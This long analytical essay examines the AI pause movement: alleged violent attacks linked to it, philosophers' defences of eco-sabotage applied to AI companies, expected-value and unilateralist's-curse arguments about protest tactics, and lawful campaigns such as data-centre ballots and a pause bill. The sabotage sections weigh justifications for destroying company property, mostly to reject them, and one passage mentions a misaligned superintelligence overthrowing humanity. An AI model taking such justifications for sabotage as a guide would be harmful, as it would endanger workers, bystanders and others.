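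Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, blames the movement's rhetoric. She told Goldman that when prominent figures keep insisting extinction is imminent, young, anxious followers looking for a purpose can become radical, even if nobody tells them to be violent. She gave the example of a 2024 documentary in which Holly Elmore of PauseAI US urges activists to grasp how little time is left, though she accepted that Elmore never advocates violence in it. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* made a similar argument about Kirchner.

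Émile Torres, a philosopher and longstanding critic of the AI safety movement, explains how this could happen to someone who has sincerely promised nonviolence. In remarks quoted by Futurism, Torres says that apocalyptic thinking inclines people to think that "maybe any measure might be justifiable". Kirchner's case fits this fairly well. He helped found a group committed to nonviolence, grew exasperated with the movement's slow progress, and allegedly lost faith in its methods.

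Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it is wrong to lump people who want regulation or a pause together with those who want to destroy technology by force. He doesn't think groups seeking regulation or a pause are to blame for violence, and he worries more about ignoring them. The Luddites, English textile workers who objected to how employers were introducing machines, turned to violence after nobody listened. Krueger similarly suspects that movements mostly turn violent when the authorities use violence against their members. He admits exceptions, including people who bombed abortion clinics and claimed to be preventing murder. That exception should worry pause advocates, because their own reasoning is similar.

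Yudkowsky thinks a movement's leaders owe the public a clear and repeated request that their followers behave, and that these leaders have made it. They can't answer for every mentally ill person who hears them. If people stopped warning of a real danger because someone might react violently, everyone else would lose the chance to prevent it. The same rule would silence the AI companies. Altman has warned that AI could end in disaster, and after the attack he wrote that the fear of AI was justified, while asking everyone to tone down their rhetoric and tactics.

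Two alleged cases can't settle the dispute, especially when one defendant's lawyers say he was having a mental health crisis. Weiss-Blatt is probably right that neither man would have turned against OpenAI without hearing that AI might end the world. But a great many people have heard that warning without hurting anyone, and the same is true of warnings about nuclear war.

How advocates warn about AI may matter more than whether they do. PauseAI says violence can come from people who feel powerless and have lost faith in democracy, so it tells its members that a pause is entirely achievable. Members have to believe this for it to help, which is easier when they can see politicians responding.

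Critics who call pause advocates inconsistent for rejecting violence may do some harm. Yudkowsky complains that some supporters of faster AI development taunt pause advocates for not being violent. He tells young people that opponents who expected to suffer from violence would never encourage it. That inference is shaky, because people taunt each other online for all sorts of reasons. But the taunters claim that violence follows from what their listeners believe, while a warning about extinction leaves open what to do. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay reports that, according to the criminal complaint in the Altman case, the suspect wanted to show that he was sincere. If the complaint is accurate, he had accepted the critics' argument.

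Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". This might work for some people, but Kirchner had that outlet and allegedly gave up on it. The man accused of attacking Altman's home left Stop AI's forum without joining anything, and nobody can say whether joining a sit-in would have changed what he did.

### Two defences of sabotage

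A few philosophers think sabotage can be right. Their cases come from the climate movement, whose members also face a large danger and slow governments. In *Eco-sabotage as Defensive Activism*, Manson (2024) starts from the common view that a person may destroy an attacker's weapon to save a life, and argues that some sabotage is defence of the same kind.

To count as defence, the sabotage must meet conditions that Manson adapts from just war theory, the branch of ethics about when it is right to fight. It needs a just cause, such as a threat to human life. It must have a fair chance of working, since an act that cannot protect anyone is not defence. The damage must be proportionate to the threat, and milder means must not be enough. Ideally, activists should first exhaust lawful methods and then civil disobedience, although an imminent threat may leave no time for either. They may target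 only property.

Saboteurs in a democracy also force their decision on everyone else. Manson therefore requires them to appeal to a value that nobody may reject, such as the right to life, rather than a moral view that only their group holds.

Manson applies these tests to Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya, who damaged the Dakota Access oil pipeline during its construction. They reportedly caused about $6 million of damage and delayed the oil by two months, and courts sentenced them to eight and six years in prison. Manson thinks there is a case for what they did, but not a straightforward one. Activists who only shut off the flow of oil, as Kenneth Ward did, are easier to defend because they destroyed almost nothing.

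Arridge (2023) argues in *Should We Blow Up a Pipeline?* that people who knowingly and wrongly harm others lose part of their claim against being harmed in return. Oil companies have known for decades that their products cause severe harm, and they lobbied against alternatives. On this view, their victims, or anyone acting for the victims, may damage the companies' property if doing so is effective and proportionate. Arridge calls this a pro tanto justification, meaning a real reason in favour that other reasons could outweigh, such as danger to bystanders, a public backlash or higher prices for the poor.

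The two philosophers differ most over necessity. On a strict view, a defender must use the least harmful means that would work. Arridge imagines an attacker so ticklish that you could stop him with a feather instead of a hard blow. You couldn't have known that, so you may strike him. Arridge judges necessity by what defenders can know and how likely each method is to succeed. This leaves room for sabotage even where a long peaceful campaign might have worked, as long as its chances were poor. Manson would not allow sabotage if peaceful means had a reasonable chance and the threat was not imminent.

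Neither philosopher defends attacks on people, so neither one's argument supports the attack on Altman's home. Manson rules out such attacks because activists can almost always target an object instead and because killing would be disproportionate. Manson adds that if nobody could draw a firm line between property and people, all sabotage would be impermissible, since the argument for it would also permit murder. Arridge doesn't prohibit attacks on people as firmly, but defends only the destruction of property and treats danger to people as a reason against it.

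### Would these defences cover an AI company?

Someone who damaged a frontier AI company's property to slow its work, without hurting anyone, could easily appeal to a shared value, because nobody disputes the right to life. It would be harder to establish the facts about the danger. Arridge can treat the harm from climate change as plainly true, and can say that oil companies' own scientists told them about it. The heads of AI companies have admitted that their products might be catastrophic, but some experts think the chance is negligible.

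Manson accepts that an increased risk to people's lives can be a just cause if a violation of their rights is highly likely. That standard is hard to meet for a danger on which experts disagree so widely. A looser one would also justify attacks like those in Britain in 2020, when people set fire to phone masts because they believed that 5G signals caused Covid-19 and thought they were defending human life. Multiplying a tiny probability by eight billion deaths would not exclude such attacks, since the arsonists could make the same calculation.

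The greater difficulty is that sabotage may not prevent the danger, even if that danger were certain. Shutting an oil pipeline for two months may mean that some of the oil is never burned, so a partial success still protects somebody. But if a saboteur held up one AI company and a rival finished a month later, everyone would face the same danger, only a month later. Yudkowsky makes the same contrast with activists who stop a single coal plant.

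Arridge suggests that sabotage can also work by frightening investors away from an industry. To slow AI this way, saboteurs would have to frighten investors everywhere, including in China, and governments that see AI as vital to their power could pay for more security. Manson argues that an act too small to succeed by itself may be a necessary part of a promising long-term strategy. But the pause movement's long-term strategy is a treaty, and if Krueger is right, sabotage would make one harder to reach.

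The danger to bystanders is also hard to judge from outside. Sabotage could hurt guards and technicians at the companies' sites, or firefighters called to the scene. Manson concedes that even the pipeline attack may have put emergency workers at risk. Frontier companies' computers also serve customers, who may include hospitals, and a saboteur couldn't reliably know who depended on them. Arridge thinks careful planning can sometimes make such risks acceptable, but nobody except the planners can check a secret plan before it is carried out.

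Manson's requirement to try milder means first would rule out sabotage for now. Police have made only seven arrests at the pause movement's two best-known blockades of frontier companies, so the movement has barely begun to use civil disobedience. Arridge's looser standard gives sabotage little support either. A campaign for legislation may be unlikely to succeed, but a law could bind every company in a country, whereas a saboteur could at best delay one or two.

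Some of these objections depend on circumstances that could change. If one company were years ahead of everyone else, and nearly all experts agreed that its next model would be deadly, a saboteur would have a just cause and could gain considerable time. Yudkowsky's point about futility would then be much weaker, and pause advocates would have to rely on their belief that violence is wrong. But a government would also have its clearest reason to act then, and would need to stop only one company.

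## How sure must activists be, and who should decide?

Being sure that AI will cause extinction affects how much an activist should be willing to give up, but it doesn't show that blocking a door would reduce the danger. Stop AI's argument that a criminal record won't matter if everyone is dead reflects a common feeling in the movement that anyone sure enough of extinction has enough reason to block a door.

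### What a high probability settles

The expected value of an action is the average of its possible results, weighted by how likely each one is. For a protest meant to reduce the risk of catastrophe, one way to write it is:

expected value = *p* × *V* × (*a* × *g* − *b* × *h*) − *c*

- *p* is the probability of catastrophe if the protest doesn't happen.
- *V* is the value at stake, here the lives of eight billion people.
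- *a* is the chance that the protest helps, and *g* is the size of the help, as a share of the risk removed.
- *b* is the chance that it backfires, and *h* is the size of the harm, as a share of the risk added.
- *c* is the direct cost, such as fines, days in jail and other people's lost work.

Suppose a blockade has a 30% chance of cutting the risk by one part in 10,000, perhaps because a legislator hears of it and introduces a bill sooner. It has a 50% chance of raising the risk by the same amount, perhaps because it alienates officials who were starting to agree, and a 20% chance of making no difference. The bracketed term is then 0.3 × 0.0001 − 0.5 × 0.0001, or −0.00002. The table shows the result in lives, before direct costs, alongside the result for a blockade with a 50% chance of cutting the risk and a 30% chance of raising it.

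| Probability of catastrophe | 30% chance of helping, 50% of backfiring | 50% chance of helping, 30% of backfiring |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1,600 | +1,600 |
| 10% | −16,000 | +16,000 |
| 90% | −144,000 | +144,000 |

The first blockade is a mistake whatever the probability of catastrophe, and a higher probability makes it a worse mistake. So an activist who answers doubts about a tactic by insisting that the danger is enormous has given a reason to be more careful about the tactic. Counting future generations doesn't justify the blockade either, because it makes *V* larger on both sides of the comparison.

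If the bracket is positive, *p* matters because the gain has to exceed the direct cost. If the jail time and lost work from the second blockade were equivalent to losing one life, the blockade would be worthwhile at any *p* above one in 160,000, so even somebody who put the chance of extinction at one in 10,000 should join in. When a protest's direct cost is this low, whether it is worthwhile depends almost entirely on whether the bracket is positive.

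Nobody can measure an effect of one part in 10,000, so these numbers only illustrate the reasoning. Activists have to judge from indirect evidence whether the effect is good or bad, and that evidence is mixed. Disruptive protest reliably makes people like the protesters less, but researchers disagree about how it affects support for the cause.

People who think doom is almost certain sometimes reply that they have nothing to lose. If the risk is 99%, a protest can add at most one percentage point and could in principle remove 99. This is a fair argument for a gamble with huge possible effects, but a sit-in would change the risk only slightly in either direction, and a 99% risk can still rise slightly. If the remaining 1% depends mostly on a treaty, a protest that makes a treaty less likely also reduces the activist's main hope of survival.

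### How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Those asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the question had four versions, and the median was about 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth.

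Newer surveys are hard to compare because they cover different events. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about an AI catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic by 2030, but that survey counted a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, and a single bad hurricane can cost that much.

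Individual answers vary much more than the medians. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that when the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely extinction or a comparable loss of control was before 2050, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg said 60–80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said nobody knew enough to give a number. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it", as quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

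People disagree about the risk partly because of what they have read. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many skilled AI researchers knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. Pause advocates can reasonably say that these researchers' low estimates deserve less weight. But hearing the arguments can also change people's estimates a lot in a short time. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) covers 89 people surveyed before and after Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke and took questions at Harvard for about an hour. Their median estimate of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from around 50% to around 70%. Of the 15 who had known little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and they also became more confident. None of the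 ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered theirs.

The audience had chosen to come to a talk with that title, and ten experts are too few to prove anything. Still, newcomers are the most likely to have become certain only recently. A group that asks volunteers to risk arrest could reasonably make them wait a few months first.

The rest of the disagreement is about questions nobody has settled. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, lists how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned superintelligence would manage to overthrow humanity, and what governments and companies will do before one exists. He concludes that neither side has grounds for confidence, and that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. Discussion doesn't reliably bring the two sides to agreement. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people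 worried about AI and 11 sceptics for a joint project to find out why they disagreed. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* puts the worried group's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics' at 0.12%.

### What a mistaken pause would cost

A successful protest would bring about a pause whether or not the danger was real, and the formula above leaves out the downsides of that pause. *p* matters most here, because the smaller the risk a pause removes, the harder those downsides are to justify.

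Critics of a pause first point to the benefits it would delay. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The experts also expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. Many forecasters doubted that new treatments would make much difference in the near term, since people die of these diseases mainly because of poverty and poor health systems.

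Suppose a two-year pause delayed that gain in the three diseases by two years, causing 2.2 million deaths, and removed a tenth of the risk of extinction. With eight billion people alive, the pause would be expected to save more lives than it lost if that risk, *p*, was above about 0.28%. On those numbers, the sceptics in the 2023 project would oppose the pause and the typical AI researcher would support it.

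The answer depends just as much on how far a pause would reduce the risk. If it removed only a hundredth of the risk, *p* would have to be above 2.8%. If losing AI's other benefits also made the delay ten times as harmful, *p* would have to be above 28%, and most researchers' estimates would support the critics. A pause without progress on alignment would fall into this last category. So pause advocates need to explain what people would do with the time, as well as why they themselves are frightened.

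Critics also object that a pause would give an advantage to less careful developers. Interfax's *Большинство американцев выступают за замедление развития ИИ* reports that President Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears China would gain. It also reports on an American poll from September 2026, in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, while 45% were worried about losing the race to other countries. Pause advocates mostly accept that rivals would carry on, which is why they want a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for coordination "encompassing all relevant companies and governments". A blockade of one company can't achieve that coordination, and might give the lead to a less careful rival.

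*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how high a probability of extinction a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster growth. A legislature is the closest thing to such a planner. It can hear from patients who might benefit from faster progress as well as from people who fear extinction, and it can reverse its decisions.

The public might well support the activists on this question. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026, 55% of Americans said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports a Politico poll from the same month, in which about half of adults in six Western countries said they would rather pause than continue for the sake of further benefits, while between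 30% and 40% would rather continue. But people who want a pause may still dislike sit-ins, so a group can't treat majority support for its demand as permission for its methods.

### The unilateralist's curse

Each group judges for itself whether a tactic would help, and it takes only one group to go ahead. Suppose ten groups are considering an action that would do harm, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one acts is about 65%. With 20 groups, it rises to about 88%. In general, if *N* groups each have a chance *q* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

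Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, everyone wants what is best for all, and each person's estimate of an action's value is as likely to be too high as too low. A harmful action can still happen because the person with the highest estimate decides. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so and hadn't, but Austin thought a few rabbits would do little harm.

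The split between PauseAI and Stop AI followed this pattern when Stop AI went ahead with blockades that PauseAI's leaders had ruled out. The other groups' restraint therefore didn't protect the movement from any harm the blockades might do. That doesn't prove the blockades were a mistake, since good ideas are also tried first by the people who favor them most.

The 65% figure is probably too high for the pause movement, because its groups don't judge independently. Their members read the same essays and often know each other. If all ten groups always reached the same conclusion, the chance of a mistaken action would go back to 10%. But then agreement among them would be weak evidence that they were right.

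The same argument applies to the companies, perhaps with more force. If several companies could build a superintelligence, the one that thinks it least dangerous will tend to go first. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that institutions often catch such errors. A chemist can propose a promising drug without much worry because later trials will check for side effects. He thinks the curse is most serious where a disaster is unlikely but enormous, regulation is weak, and the technology is new, and he says future AI meets all three conditions. By his reasoning, a frontier company has more reason to defer to others than protesters holding a sit-in at its door, whom the police can remove the same day. But removing the protesters doesn't undo the impression the sit-in has made, which is the harm that worries other pause groups.

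### Whom to ask first

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. The simplest is for everyone who could act to share what they know and try to agree. This takes little effort, but the worried experts and the sceptics in the 2023 project talked at length and still disagreed.

Alternatively, each group can adjust its own judgement. If it is the only one in favour of direct action, it should ask what the others have noticed that it hasn't. Sensible bidders at an auction make a similar adjustment, offering less than the item seems worth because the winner is usually the person who overestimated it most.

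*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, calculates how much this correction helps. In one case, 15 people each judge correctly 75% of the time whether an action is good. If they all act on their own impression, a harmful action would go ahead 99% of the time. If they allow for the curse, each person who likes the idea should act only about 15% of the time. A harmful action would then go ahead about 43% of the time, but the group would also miss a good action about 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

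The remaining remedy is for activists to keep their own opinion but act according to the law, a vote, or a guess at how a vote would go. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers. The moratorium held until the following February, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety guidelines. This is an encouraging example for pause advocates, although it involved far fewer people and much less money than AI does.

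Deferring to the law would rule out civil disobedience, so a group considering a blockade would have to rely on a vote, and it is not obvious who should get to vote. Bostrom and colleagues see a case for including everyone the action would affect, and another for excluding anyone who would ignore the result. Frontier companies shouldn't get a veto over protests against themselves. The people with the best claim to a vote are probably those who share the activists' goal and would suffer if the tactic backfired, such as other pause groups, researchers who lobby governments, and worried employees. Machine learning experts have no special insight into protest tactics, and someone who has studied how protest movements win and lose is better placed to judge a sit-in.

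The strongest objection to deference is that it would have stopped much necessary dissent. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* lists Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, among those who were right to act against prevailing opinion. It argues that people already have enough reasons to conform, including loyalty to friends and the threat of prison, and don't need another. Martin Luther King would have achieved nothing in Birmingham if he had deferred to the clergymen who criticised his protests.

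Bostrom and colleagues accept much of this. They doubt that universal deference would have made history go better, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved. They reply that people may remember unilateral acts that turned out well and forget the failures, and they suggest that a vote that included outsiders might have gone Ellsberg's way. One reader of the LessWrong objection adds that Ellsberg's colleagues were poor judges of the common good because they were implicated in what the papers revealed.

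But King acted with local black leaders, and the clergymen were outside the campaign. Stop AI's position is weaker, because the people who objected to its tactics wanted almost the same thing it did and had been working alongside its founders.

Another reader offers the motto "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally". Under this rule, members of Stop AI would go on arguing for blockades as loudly as they liked, which keeps the movement from settling into a comfortable consensus, but they wouldn't blockade anything until they had persuaded a good share of the other groups. They wouldn't need everyone's agreement, because a unanimity rule would let the most cautious group block anything, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Bostrom and colleagues include such vetoes in their account, and mention treaties that fail because one signatory won't ratify. A worldwide pause would be vulnerable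 to the same problem.

### Acts that need less certainty

How sure activists need to be that a protest will help depends on how the possible harm compares with the possible help. If a protest must either help or backfire, the bracket in the formula is positive when *a* is greater than *h* ÷ (*g* + *h*). Activists therefore need to be more than 20% sure if the possible harm is a quarter of the possible help, more than 50% sure if the two are equal, and more than 90% sure if the harm is nine times the help.

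If a lawful rally fails, its organisers lose an afternoon, so they can reasonably try one on a hunch. A blockade can put off the employees and officials the movement most needs, so activists need better evidence than a hunch before they try one. Sabotage can't be undone, and it might do lasting damage to the chance of a treaty.

Reversible acts need less certainty for the same reason, though Bostrom and colleagues caution that such acts still have the problem. People waste effort undoing them, and the damage may happen before anyone notices it. A protester's arrest is reversible in that the protester is released, but the photographs remain online.

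It also matters who is harmed if the activists are wrong. Someone who fasts or goes to jail over a danger that turns out to be imaginary has mostly wasted their own time, and adults may do that without asking permission. A group that stopped a company's work would make its staff and customers, and perhaps patients who had no say, bear the consequences of a possible mistake. It would need to be confident about *p* as well as about the tactic, because it would be enforcing a pause on people who might reasonably think the danger small. People who hold a sit-in only to ask the public to think again leave that decision with the public, so they can be less sure of both.

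Hunger strikes and willing arrests are harder to justify by this standard than they look, because they have drawbacks for other people too. PauseAI's volunteers have to answer for Stop AI's arrests when they talk to a legislator, and an engineer who walks past a starving man may become more defensive. Other activists may copy a fast, including some who are less careful about their health. A hunger striker who consults nobody is making a choice for the rest of the movement, although a smaller one than a group that chains a door does.

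Hunger strikers may also misjudge the value of risking their lives. People in AI safety who criticised the September 2025 fasts thought the strikers felt powerless and were doing what seemed fitting, without a clear idea of how it would change anything. The critics argued that a company can ignore a striker who isn't prepared to die, and that a striker who does die could have done far more for the movement by living. Some wanted a firm rule against sacrificing one's life, because people have often done it for nothing, and because a movement that admired such deaths might encourage people who were already suicidal.

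Defenders of the strikers replied that risking one's own life differs importantly from risking somebody else's, a distinction medical ethics recognises when researchers experiment on themselves. They also argued that, at a 10% chance of extinction, giving up one life is worthwhile if it removes more than one part in 800 million of the risk.

The arithmetic is right, but almost any dramatic gesture would pass that test on paper, so passing it doesn't show that a sacrifice is useful. The arithmetic also compares dying with doing nothing. A 22-year-old could spend decades organising, lobbying or doing research, and the fast has to be worth more than that work. Elliot Callender's conditions allow for this, because he will stop if he finds a better use for his time.

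## Have lawful means been exhausted?

Rawls and Brownlee both expect protesters to try lawful means in good faith before they break the law, unless those means clearly would not succeed in time. Stop AI began blockading OpenAI in September 2024, only 16 months after Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI. Lawful campaigns have achieved much more since then, but almost none of it restricts training runs.

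### What "exhausted" could mean

No movement could exhaust lawful means in the literal sense of trying all of them, because it could always start another petition.

A more reasonable standard is that activists have tried everything with a fair chance of working. Activists can deceive themselves about whether they have met it, because someone who already wants to block a door will tend to underrate lobbying. The answer also depends on what they are demanding. For example, lawful means might have failed to win a conditional promise from chief executives, while lawful efforts towards a treaty might have barely begun.

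Activists may also argue that lawful means are working, but too slowly. To show this, they need a forecast of how fast both AI and politics will move. If legislation is too slow, that is also a reason against sit-ins meant to win over legislators, because those take effect only when a law passes.

### Votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, which has fewer than a thousand people. Other trackers count a few more measures, and FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports 44 successes, 21 of them in Ohio.

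Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens proposed more than half of the measures and that 77% of voters sided against the industry. It also quotes an estimate by the campaign group Data Center Resistance that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group has an interest in a high figure, but even a much smaller gap would show that volunteers can beat a rich industry in a vote.

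Many of the measures that Mother Jones describes as bans and halts are narrower. Some last only 180 days, and the most common kind limits a site's power demand, typically to 25 megawatts. That would still keep out the largest projects. Meta has signed an agreement for 7,000 megawatts, 280 times that limit, for one site in Louisiana (Tom's Hardware, *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion*, 2026).

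Local opponents had been stopping projects long before the election. *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (Random Lengths News, 2026) cites a finding by the energy news site Heatmap that developers cancelled at least $260 billion of projects in the first nine months of the year after sustained local opposition. About half of the projects that met such opposition were cancelled.

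Other estimates differ. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts 75 projects worth about $130 billion that opponents blocked or delayed from January to March, and the same group found 45 worth $68 billion in the next three months. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives $64 billion for July to September, about half of Heatmap's figure for the same months. Some developers might have dropped their plans anyway. But by any of these estimates, people who went to council meetings and signed petitions have held up far more computing power than people who staged sit-ins.

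It is less clear that lawful means have slowed AI. The largest technology companies still expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026. Analysts quoted in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* think projects may simply move to other states. State law often protects projects that already have approval, and according to National Law Review, existing data centres should become more valuable as new ones become harder to build. A frontier company that has already secured its computing power might gain an advantage over rivals that haven't.

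Most of these voters also had other worries. An organiser in Florida told Mother Jones that people on the doorstep kept bringing up utility bills and data centres. A town that wins a limit on a data centre's electricity use has not voted for a pause, because the limit doesn't restrict what the chips may compute.

### Marches

The pause movement's marches are small. More than 300 people marched in London in February 2026, and hundreds marched there again in November, according to Yeni Şafak. The March and November protests in San Francisco were smaller. By comparison, opponents of data centres held 142 protests in 42 states on one weekend in July.

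These numbers are weak evidence that marching doesn't work, because no government has yet faced a mass movement for a pause. A pessimist could reply that the small crowds are themselves a failure, since most Americans tell pollsters they want AI to slow down but almost none of them march. But people joined PauseAI much faster after the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation, so turnout probably hasn't reached its limit.

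### A pause bill in Congress

In September 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which contains the movement's main demand. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. Sanders had already proposed a moratorium on new data centres (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*).

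The bill would pause work on AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). PauseAI proposed the same threshold in 2024. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not yet public. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

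*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, presents the bill as a way to hold companies to their word, since OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have each promised to halt or delay development if their models outgrow their safeguards.

Both versions of the bill are in committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. The sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, which will be friendlier. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, wants a pause to top the party's agenda on its first day in control.

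The Democrats' majority is not large enough to enact a pause on its own. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a pause would need at least four Republicans even if every Democrat supported it. President Trump would probably veto it, since he told reporters in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which is 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate than the Democrats have. Trump's term runs until January 2029.

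Not every Democrat or safety group would support the superintelligence ban either. The Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Milder laws have better prospects. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus. Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, is rewriting a frontier AI bill to require companies to disclose their use of RSI and submit to audits. Lau and colleagues also report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would reduce their powers. Such delays are ordinary, but they hurt a movement that thinks it has only a year or two.

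States may act sooner. California's legislature passed a bill on the safety of large models in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in the same month that Stop AI began its blockades. A year later he signed a weaker law that requires frontier companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. So one of the movement's early lawful efforts failed at first and then partly succeeded, although the new law doesn't stop anyone from training a model.

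### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Most pause advocates ultimately want a treaty, which would need the United States and China. Sanders publicly asked Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to negotiate one before they met in Washington in September 2026. The two leaders instead agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

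Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, both agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's account promised more cooperation on AI but gave no details. Nothing either side announced would limit the training of models.

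The summit may not have brought a treaty any closer. Three days earlier, the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Trump says America leads by at least a year and sees no reason to share its work, although Epoch AI estimates the gap at seven months on average. A president who thinks he is winning has little reason to agree to stop, and even if he doubted his lead, he might fear that the other side would cheat.

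An incident channel could still be useful. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August, though they had been negotiating over testing for years. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### What staff can do that outsiders can't

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea.

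The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and its signatories didn't promise to do anything. The commentator thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this let so many sign, since they could agree to prepare for a slowdown without agreeing on when it should start or how bad the danger is. The letter still makes it harder for a legislator to dismiss a slowdown as an outsider's idea. In September, Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all said development should slow. Sanders replied that people racing towards a cliff should "hit the brakes", as NDTV Profit's *'Hit The Brakes'* (2026) reports.

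Employees can do more than sign letters, because an experienced research team is much harder to replace than a broken lock. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within a week. They were defending the company's leadership, but a threat on that scale to refuse work on a dangerous project would be just as hard to resist.

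In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon drone contract, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. But the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, and Google dropped its promise in 2025. Google had also become less tolerant of staff protest. In 2024 it dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins at its offices against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

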